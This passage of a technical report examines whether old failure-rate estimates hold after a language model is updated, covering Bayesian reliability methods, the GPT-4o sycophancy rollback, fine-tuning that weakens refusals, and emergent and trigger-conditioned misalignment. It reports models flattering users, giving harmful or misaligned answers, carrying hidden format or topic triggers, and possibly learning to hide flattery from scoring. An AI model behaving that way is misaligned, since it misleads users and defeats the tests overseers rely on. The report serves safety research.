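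Some evidence suggests that smaller changes to a model harm its other abilities less on average. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the amount a model forgets during fine-tuning depends on its KL divergence from the original, measured on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and lost performance on other tasks. Both papers measured ordinary task performance, so their results tell us little about failures too rare to affect it.

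Another problem with the reply is that even a large rise in the rate of a rare failure can add very little divergence. A rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 accounts for only about 0.00036 nats. If the whole change amounts to 26 nats, as in Felicio's typical 4-bit copy over a text of 972 bytes, this is less than one part in 70,000 of the total. An update can therefore have nearly all of its effect elsewhere and still make the failure a hundred times more common. To rely on the reply, a developer needs evidence about this particular failure.

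### Evidence about where the change went

One kind of evidence is what the update trained the model to do. If a developer fine-tunes a travel assistant on timetables and nothing in the data resembles a dangerous request, there is less reason to expect a large rise in dangerous answers than if the data reward the model for never refusing. This evidence indicates the likely direction of the change, but not how large a rise could be. It can also be misleading, because fine-tuning can change behaviour that does not appear in its examples.

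A developer can estimate the successor's failure rate by reweighting the predecessor's logged responses, using importance sampling with the predecessor as the proposal and the successor as the target. If the logged failures are on average three times as likely under the successor, the estimated failure rate triples. Unlike an overall divergence between the two models, this estimate depends only on how the probabilities of failures changed.

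But estimating the successor's failure rate by reweighting the predecessor's logged responses requires many responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that an accurate estimate of a rare event needs roughly e^L samples. Here L is the KL divergence of the successor's failing responses from all of the predecessor's responses. If the predecessor fails with probability r₀, L is at least ln(1/r₀), so the log must hold at least about 1/r₀ responses, or a million for a failure rate of 1 in a million. If the successor's failures are also worded differently, with a divergence of 5 nats from the predecessor's failures, the number rises by a factor of e⁵, to about 150 million.

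A developer whose original test found no failures cannot use this method on that test's log, because the log contains no failures to reweight. Logged responses from a deliberately less safe copy contain more failures, so the developer may need fewer responses. As Angell and colleagues point out, the method still requires that the proposal can give every response the target can give.

Measuring the overall divergence more precisely is not a good substitute. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) explains that computing it exactly is generally too hard, so researchers estimate it from samples. *Retaining by Doing*, for instance, used 100 examples. If the successor fails once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing no failure, and the estimate will then miss the part of the divergence that comes from failures.

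Outside testers who can only send requests to a hosted model and read the replies cannot compute the successor's probability for an old response, and they usually don't know what the update trained. If the provider has withdrawn the predecessor, they can't compute its probabilities either. They can compare text sampled before and after the update, but they need very large samples to detect a change in the rate of a rare failure.

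### Equal averages with a hundredfold difference

Developers often judge an update by whether average scores have stayed about the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that compressed models mostly kept their accuracy within 1% even though many answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Average scores can miss even more of the change when failures are rare.

Suppose a garden-supply company has an assistant that answers questions about plants and pesticides. Out of every million answers, 920,000 are right and 80,000 are wrong. Of the wrong answers, 79,999 are harmless, such as a bad planting date, and one tells the customer to mix two products that together give off a poisonous gas. The company then fine-tunes the assistant to be more concise. Accuracy is still exactly 92%, but now 100 of the 80,000 wrong answers recommend that mixture.

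The rate of dangerous answers has risen from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, with no effect on the accuracy score. If the company tests the new version on 1,000 questions, it has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. At 50,000 answers a day, the old version gave a dangerous answer about once every 20 days, and the new one gives about five a day.

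## The argument that the new version is at least as safe as the old one

A developer can argue that an old estimate still holds without showing that the update was small. If the old version has a good record and the developer has reasons to believe the new one is no worse, any upper bound on the old version's failure rate should hold for the new one too.

Nobody can be certain of the old version's failure rate, or that the new version is no worse. Researchers at City, University of London, have worked out how confident we can be in the new version given both doubts. They had safety-critical software in mind, such as the programs that shut down a nuclear reactor, but their mathematics applies to any system that fails independent trials with a fixed probability, as long as the trials resemble real use.

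### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. When failures are rare, the conclusion can depend heavily on details of the prior that few people could defend. A prior for two versions is even harder to defend, because it must also describe how their failure rates are related.

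Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs they can defend, such as being 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that gives the worst answer given the test results. If that answer is acceptable, so is the answer from every other prior that fits.

The worst prior represents only a cautious reading of the stated beliefs, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. It usually puts all its probability on a few exact failure rates, which looks absurd as a description of anyone's opinion. They add that this prior changes with the question being asked, and that even small departures from independent trials can change the results significantly.

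### From 95% and 90% to 85%

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied the method to an old system and its replacement. The assessor states two beliefs about the old failure rate r₀ and the new one r₁:

P(r₀ ≤ p) = 1 − α

P(r₁ ≤ r₀) = c

So α is the doubt about the old bound p, and c is the confidence that the successor is no worse. If both statements are true, then r₁ ≤ r₀ ≤ p, and the old bound holds for the successor. The probability that at least one of them is false is at most α + (1 − c). Therefore

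P(r₁ ≤ p) ≥ c − α

If we are 95% confident that the old version's failure rate is at most p, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse, we can be at least 85% confident that the new version's rate is also at most p. In the worst case, the two errors never occur together and either one puts the new version's rate above p, so their probabilities add up to 15%. Assuming the errors are independent would raise the guarantee only to 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90).

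The doubts also add up over a series of updates. A developer who makes five updates and is 90% sure about each can guarantee only 45% confidence at the end.

(The 95% here is a degree of belief, not the confidence level of an upper confidence bound. For a test without failures, the two numbers nearly coincide if the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.)

### What the successor's own trials add

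Littlewood and colleagues mainly studied the successor's expected failure rate, which is the average of its possible rates weighted by their probabilities. Before any trials of the successor, the worst case is

1 − (c − α)(1 − p)

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the predecessor fails at most once in 1,000 trials and 90% sure that the successor is no worse. Under the worst prior consistent with these beliefs, the 1% and 10% doubts do not overlap, so there is an 11% chance that the successor fails every time. Its expected failure rate is then about 11%.

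A few clean trials rule that successor out. The main theorem gives the worst-case expected rate S after n of them. Writing M for c − α, it is

S = [ M · p(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − M) · z(1 − z)ⁿ ] / [ M(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − M)(1 − z)ⁿ ]

This is an average of two failure rates, p and a higher rate z, each weighted by the probability of a clean test at that rate. The worst z is high enough to raise the average but low enough that the successor could plausibly have passed. After 1,000 clean trials, the worst z is about 2 in 1,000.

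| Clean trials of the successor | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The first few trials lower the result a lot, but no number of trials brings it below 0.1%, the old bound. The assessor never claimed that the predecessor's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000 or that the successor was better than the predecessor, so the worst prior includes neither assumption.

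The 85% guarantee is even harder to raise. In the worst case, the successor's failure rate is exactly p with 85% probability and slightly above p with 15% probability. Clean trials can't distinguish two nearly equal rates, so the guarantee stays at 85% however many the successor passes. They do raise confidence in a looser bound. If p is 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed confidence that the successor's rate is at most 2 in 1,000 rises to 94% after 1,000 clean trials and 99% after 3,000. But after 3,000 clean trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the successor's rate without using any evidence from the predecessor.

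To get below the old bound, the assessor has to say how likely it is that the predecessor was much better than p. Littlewood and colleagues tried a full prior distribution for the predecessor's failure rate, with an average of about 1 in 1,000. If the assessor is certain that the successor is no worse, 100,000 clean trials reduce the successor's worst-case expected rate to 26 in a million. An ordinary calculation that ignores the predecessor would need about 175,000 clean trials to give 99% confidence in that rate. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the successor is no worse, the worst-case expected rate after 100,000 clean trials is 114 in a million, and the ordinary calculation would give 99% confidence in that rate after only about 40,000. The comparison is rough because an expected rate and a 99% bound are different kinds of claim, but a modest doubt about the update can evidently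 cancel the whole benefit of the old record.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that reusing the predecessor's distribution as the successor's prior is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the successor is no worse. In the example above, it would give an expected failure rate of 9 in a million after 100,000 clean trials, about a third of the worst-case figure. This is because a successor can improve on a bad predecessor and still be unsafe. If the predecessor's failure rate was very high, a successor with the same rate would soon fail a test, but one with a middling rate could pass and stay in use.

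### When a better record lowers confidence

A "proven in use" argument treats the good record of a related system, or of the same system in other conditions, as evidence about the system being assessed. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out that a widely used safety standard accepts such a record only if the system and conditions are identical. They argue that this is too strict because small changes can radically reduce reliability but rarely do.

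They also assume the assessor believes that both versions probably meet an engineering goal, a failure rate well below the bound the assessor needs to establish. Successful trials of the successor can then raise confidence in that bound, because a system that meets the goal passes tests noticeably more often than one at the bound. The table applies one of their formulas to a bound of 1 in 1,000 and a goal of 1 in 100,000. The assessor is 90% sure that each version meets the goal and 95% sure that the successor is no worse than the predecessor.

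| Clean trials of the predecessor | Guaranteed confidence in the successor's bound | Clean trials of the successor needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | about 810 |
| 1,000 | 92% | about 440 |
| 5,000 | 94% | about 170 |
| 100,000 | 86% | about 1,100 |
| 500,000 | 10% | about 5,200 |

Without a predecessor, the assessor would start at 90% and need about 750 clean trials. A predecessor with 5,000 clean trials cuts that number by more than three-quarters, but one with half a million makes it far larger.

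An assessor who is 95% sure that the successor is no worse than the predecessor leaves a 5% chance that it is worse, without specifying which predecessor failure rates go with that chance. In the worst prior, this 5% falls on the case where the predecessor never fails and the successor's failure rate is just above the bound. The longer the predecessor runs without failing, the more probable this case becomes, because a predecessor that never fails is the best explanation for a long clean record.

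Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience does not support such a belief. They reply that nothing the assessor stated rules it out. The belief also makes some sense. If the predecessor was an exceptionally good product of its development process, another product of the same process will probably be closer to average, so a superb record is a reason to expect the next version to be worse.

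Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the effect with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be able to say that the successor is no worse with probability c whatever the predecessor's true failure rate is. As the predecessor's clean record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence in the successor then tends to

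c(1 − ε)ᵐ / [ c(1 − ε)ᵐ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ᵐ ]

Here ε is the engineering goal and m is the number of clean trials of the successor. When m = 0, the formula reduces to c. In the example above, the guarantee would tend to 95% instead of collapsing, and 1,000 clean trials of the successor would raise it to 98%. The proof covers only this limit, not records of ordinary length.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues compare two cases to show which evidence justifies the stronger belief, unconditional improvement. In the first, engineers change a design to correct its known weaknesses, and an analysis of both designs shows that the new one is safer. This evidence supports the stronger belief, apart from the chance of an error in the analysis. In the second, engineers build a separate replacement by a better method, and past experience shows that products of that method usually fail less often. This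 evidence supports only the weaker belief, because it concerns typical products of the two methods rather than these two systems.

### Giving the old trials less weight

Instead of stating a probability that the successor is no worse, a developer can count the old trials at a discount. Statisticians do this with a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. For 30,000 clean trials at one-tenth weight,

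[ (1 − p)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ]⁰·¹ = (1 − p)³'⁰⁰⁰

so they count as 3,000, and the bound loosens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the successor also passes 2,000 trials of its own, the total is 5,000 and the bound is 1 in 1,667.

If the predecessor's record contains no failures, giving that record a weight of one-tenth produces the same bound on the successor's failure rate as assuming that the successor fails at most ten times as often. The choice of weight is therefore a claim about how much the update could have changed the failure rate, and it needs evidence even when the discount is meant as a precaution.

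*A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) reports that the weight usually comes either from expert opinion before the analysis or from a measure of conflict between the old and new data. The second method has a known weakness. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen (2023) proved for a broad class of models that a weight estimated from the data shrinks to zero if there is any discrepancy between the old and new data, but does not converge to one when they agree completely.

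Rare failures cause the opposite problem, because the data seldom show a discrepancy even when there is one. Suppose the predecessor fails once in 100,000 responses and the successor once in 10,000. If the predecessor is tested on 30,000 trials and the successor on 2,000, there is about a 61% chance that neither fails, and the two records would then agree despite a tenfold rise in the failure rate.

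Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that best predicts the new data. For a single failure rate, N old trials should count as

E = 1 / (1/N + 2D)

where D is the KL divergence per trial between the old and new pass-or-fail distributions. However large N is, E cannot exceed 1/(2D). If the failure rate has doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the old record is worth at most about 16,000 trials, even if it contains billions. If the rate has risen tenfold, it is worth at most about 750.

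The formula relies on large-sample mathematics, so these figures are only rough when there are few or no failures. It is also designed for accurate prediction rather than caution. To use it, the developer needs to know roughly how much the failure rate has changed, which is what they are trying to find out.

A long clean record for the predecessor can even delay the discovery that the successor fails more often. Suppose a developer has 30 million clean trials of the predecessor and counts them at full weight when estimating the successor's failure rate. The successor then fails 10 times in 10,000 trials. Its estimated failure rate is 1 in 1,000 from its own trials, but about 1 in 3 million from the pooled data.

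Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, warn that the more data an assessor has on the old system, the more slowly the estimate moves to the new system's true rate. They recommend estimating the effect of the change itself, which they think only expert judgement can do. They also caution that uncertainty about this effect often outweighs the information in the old data.

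### What could support "no worse" for a language model

In the City papers, the reasons to believe that a new system is no worse than the old one include an added safety check, a repaired fault and a better development method. An added check fits some language model updates well. Suppose a provider leaves a chatbot's weights alone and adds a filter that replaces some responses with a fixed refusal. If the judge does not count refusals as failures and the filter affects nothing else, the failure rate on the same inputs cannot rise, because the old system would also have given every harmful response that still gets through. This holds whatever the old failure rate was, so it supports unconditional improvement.

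Retraining a language model to fix one kind of failure can also change its other answers. An engineer who edits a few lines of an ordinary program can trace which other parts depend on them, but a language model has no separate piece of code for each kind of failure. If a developer trains a medical chatbot on corrected examples of dangerous drug doses, the training changes weights that also produce its answers about poisons and self-harm, and nobody can list which of those answers will change.

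The remaining evidence is the development method, which supports a reasonable case. The developer used the recipe that produced a safe predecessor, and may have started from its weights, so much of what made the predecessor safe has probably survived. The developer also added safety data aimed at known failures, and the successor passed broad tests that would have exposed a general collapse in its behaviour. Together, these facts make it more likely than not that the successor is at least as safe. Littlewood and colleagues reach a similar judgement about ordinary bug fixes, and cautiously suggest setting c, the confidence that the new version is no worse, at 0.5. However, combined with 95% confidence in the old version's bound, a c of 0.5 guarantees only 45% confidence that the bound holds for the successor.

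Each part of this case has a weakness. A good recipe is evidence about the models it typically produces, but the predecessor may have been safer than most of them by chance, since repeating the training with another random seed can give a model with a different failure rate. In this situation, a better record for the predecessor can lower confidence in the successor. Added safety data may reduce the failures it covers while others become more common. Many updates are meant to make the model more capable or cheaper to run rather than safer. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that improving a system's performance does not imply improving its safety, and they leave such updates to future work.

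When failures are rare, passing broad tests adds little evidence that the new version is as safe as the old one. Suppose the predecessor fails once in 100,000 responses. The developer is 90% sure that the successor has the same rate and gives a 10% chance to a rate ten times higher. After 3,000 clean trials of the successor, the developer should be only 92% sure that the rates match. Reaching 99% would take about 27,000 clean trials, and those trials alone would put an upper bound of about 1 in 9,000 on the successor's failure rate.

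The developer could also set c from experience, by counting how often earlier updates made this kind of failure more common. Some newer models have been less safe than the ones they replaced, so the count may not be zero. Even if it is, the rule of three applies to updates as it does to responses, so the developer would need about 30 comparable updates, none of which made the failure more common, to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such updates don't. They would also need to have measured the rare failure rate before and after each one, which is the testing they hoped to avoid.

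## Retraining and fine-tuning: side effects on behaviour nobody meant to change

Retraining a model to improve one thing can also change other behaviour. One such update is unusually well documented because the developer withdrew it within days and then explained how it had passed review.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published this timeline on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

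ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Willison (2025), also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, reproduces a reply in which the updated model called a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius".

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes the resulting model. The April update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

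Changes can look fine one at a time and still fail together. In a made-up example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user approval scores them 0.4 and 0.9. All the weight starts on the main signal, and each of three changes moves 15% of the total to user approval. After one change, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.56. After two, the scores are 0.68 and 0.62, so training still favours honesty. After all three, they are 0.62 and 0.68, and training favours flattery.

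This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's account does not describe an experiment that adds or removes the changes one at a time. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) starts from a similar idea and has a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how likely the trained model is to become more sycophantic if the reward overweights a particular value. Such ratings can suggest what to test after the rewards change, but they do not measure the effect.

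OpenAI's review before launch had four main parts.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt in use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No separate result reported, but a failure would have blocked the launch |
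| Small A/B tests | User ratings, preferences and usage, compared with the old version | Users seemed to like it |

Test results were good, but a few experts were uneasy. The company launched the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings were also part of the training reward, so more flattery could have improved the results.

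OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no launch test measured it. The company therefore had no estimate of the old version's sycophancy rate to apply to the new version or compare it against. The other tests could not provide one, because a model can write good code and refuse malicious requests and still flatter its users often.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o by releasing new weights, as the newsletter Interconnects points out. The prompt edit on Sunday night was a temporary fix, as Willison explains. Some accounts mistakenly describe the update itself as a change to the system prompt, including Glitchwire's *When Helpfulness Backfires*, which claims that OpenAI updated GPT-4o's system message on 25 April. Someone who believed this might conclude that restoring the old prompt would also restore the old failure rate.

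### Sycophancy in later models

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives sycophancy scores, where lower is better, on a fixed set of messages that resemble real use and could draw out the behaviour. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, its successor gpt-5-main scored 0.052, and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was less common in gpt-5-main than in GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

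OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. A model can learn to score well while still flattering people in ways the scoring doesn't detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that such training will only make the behaviour harder to notice. The results from real traffic are some evidence against this, since they do not depend on a fixed set of messages. But if the scoring misses subtle flattery, it will do so in real conversations too.

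On a test of forbidden content, the new model, gpt-5-main, also did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. It was also worse at putting OpenAI's instructions ahead of those from developers and users. OpenAI could detect these changes because it ran the same tests on both models.

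In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model and included new tests, such as one for emotional reliance. OpenAI claimed that the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80% in conversations where people showed signs of distress.

Sycophancy figures depend heavily on what a test counts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses separate tests for abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, for siding with the user's stated opinions, and for social sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tests longer conversations. With an ordinary system prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios in *FIGS*. Across the eight models in the study, 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test of single replies would have missed them. The 27.4% is not comparable with gpt-5-main's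 score of 0.052, which comes from different conversations and scoring.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Companies often fine-tune a model for their own purposes on examples that contain nothing dangerous. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that this can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

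Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the effect on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They started with the released version of each model and two versions that they had trained further, one on 256 safety examples and the other on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned each version for five passes over 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after this fine-tuning, they counted harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of a few hundred harmful requests.

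Guo and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. The table shows the share of requests to which Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer.

| Starting version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
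| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

If a model fails on none of a few hundred requests, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. For that bound to hold after the ordinary fine-tuning, a developer would have had to multiply it by at least 60 or so for one version and 85 for the other. No one would have guessed a factor that large from 100 harmless examples.

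The old results did not predict which version would be safer after fine-tuning. The version with 256 safety examples had a better record than the released model before fine-tuning but a worse one afterwards, in all three columns. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 examples made the released model safer, so the direction of the change depended on the training method and on the model's earlier training.

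General ability scores were a poor warning of harmful behaviour. After LoRA training on 100 examples, the version with 256 safety examples scored about one point higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1.6 points higher on BoolQ, a test of reading comprehension, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 24.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning did more visible damage to general ability, at least for Llama, whose released model lost almost 14 points on MMLU. The released Qwen model lost less than 5 points on MMLU and less than 1 on BoolQ, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

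Choosing the fine-tuning examples more carefully did not prevent the problem either. Some researchers attribute the problem to the few harmless examples that change the weights in the same direction as harmful training would. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that showed this tendency least. After fine-tuning on these, every version of Llama still gave harmful answers more than 52% of the time.

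The effect doesn't seem to be limited to Alpaca. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths problems substantially reduced the safety of two small models, though less than training on harmful data did. But these are all small models, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones are as fragile. Other researchers attribute much of the damage to aggressive training settings, so an update with gentler settings might do less harm.

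### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

A model with weakened refusals gives harmful answers to people who ask for them. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that a model can also give harmful answers to harmless requests, a stranger side effect that they call emergent misalignment.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, as expected. It also praised Nazi ideology, claimed that AI should enslave humans, and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

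Training unrelated to these questions raised the failure rate on them from 0% to 20%, which is a large effect. The researchers chose the questions for the study, so 20% is not a failure rate for everyday use.

After fine-tuning, an estimate for one kind of failure can stay accurate while an estimate for another no longer holds. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who repeated only the refusal tests would have seen little change and missed the broad misalignment. Models that the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests had weak refusals but no comparable broad misalignment.

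Training on secure code did not cause the effect, so training on code alone does not explain it. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues had a model continue sequences of numbers under an instruction to be evil, then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the results. This also caused misalignment, mostly when the test questions had a similar format to the training data. Stopping training early doesn't look like a dependable remedy, because in an open coding model misalignment began to grow after about 40 training steps, while the model was still getting better at the task.

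Later work has produced the effect with other models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%.

A careful reviewer would probably reject the training data used in these experiments, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that a developer who checks the data before an update can still miss a problem. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had the resulting misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Developers often train one model on the output of another, and in this case reading the output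 would not have revealed the problem.

### What might explain the side effects

Fine-tuning that weakens refusals seems to leave the model's ability to recognise harmful requests largely intact, but to reduce how much that recognition affects the answer. Guo and colleagues examined how strongly the internal values at each layer favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and became stronger.

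When Guo and colleagues made each answer begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. A fixed phrase contains no information about what is harmful, so the model must have kept some of that knowledge after fine-tuning. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that process sound, which refuse less often after fine-tuning but still detect harm.

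Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's output from the original model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the answer begins. This restored 97% of the original preference for refusal, and they conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. The result is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because the model does almost nothing after the final layer except calculate the next token's probabilities. Copying that layer's output should therefore restore most of the original behaviour wherever the change began.

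*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed explanations for weakened refusals: safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, it depends on a small share of the weights, and the much larger body of pretraining data pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. These could all be partly true, and any of them would help to explain why refusals can collapse when general ability hardly changes.

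A popular explanation for emergent misalignment is that bad code, bad medical advice and other bad behaviour share internal features, so training a model on one strengthens the rest. Some researchers describe the result as an evil persona. Earlier work supported the shared-features explanation by taking the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and ordinary answers. This difference is a direction in the model's activation space, and it was very similar across models trained on different bad data.

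Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the similarity between directions depends on the format of the data. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, those from bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77 in one model, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned. It therefore seems unlikely that a single feature underlies all emergent misalignment, though related kinds of data may well share one.

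Li and colleagues propose that the damage spreads to prompts that the model represents similarly to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training data in the model's internal space. Afterwards, a judge scored the model's answers for evil content. Across 12 combinations of model and data, prompts closer to the centre tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and score.

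Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that internal values from before the fine-tuning could help predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. The shifts that fine-tuning caused on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on test prompts.

A developer can compute the distances before the update and use them to decide which tests to repeat. They are less useful for correcting an old estimate. Li and colleagues plotted averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer that gave the best correlation, so predictions for a single prompt would probably be less accurate. A correlation also indicates only which prompts will do worse than others, not the failure rate for any of them.

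### Whether safety data restores the old rate

A developer who knows about these side effects can mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data or run more safety training afterwards. On the test that Guo and colleagues used, 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

The repaired model failed on 0% of the requests, but a test of this size shows only that its true failure rate on such requests is probably below about 1%. The repair could therefore look complete even if the model still failed much more often than its predecessor.

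A repair can also hold for ordinary test questions and fail for others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The researchers then used a system prompt that asked for each answer as a Python string, a format like that of the training data. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

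The trigger can be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them harmless and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the user's complaint was changed from being bored on a road trip to being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Safety training afterwards worked better than mixing. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good chat answers. With the Python prompt, 0.41% of the model's answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The exact ratio is uncertain because 0.41% is only roughly 10 answers out of 2,400. But the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with this prompt, so the 10,000 good answers had not fully removed the misalignment.

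A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, such as telling the model that it is evil. The developer omits the instruction when the model is in use. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question had a certain format. With inoculation, most of the trained models almost never did so, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Instructions forbidding the behaviour could also trigger it, apparently because they shared a few words with the original. Training on the model's own answers reduced such effects in some models but didn't remove them.

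A repair may restore a model on one measure but not on another. The study of Llama-3.3-70B tested two methods that adjust the model's internal values towards honesty while it answers. Both raised the fine-tuned model's score on an honesty test from 46% to at least 74%, above the original model's 56%. But they reduced its rate of misaligned answers only from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%, compared with 0% for the original.

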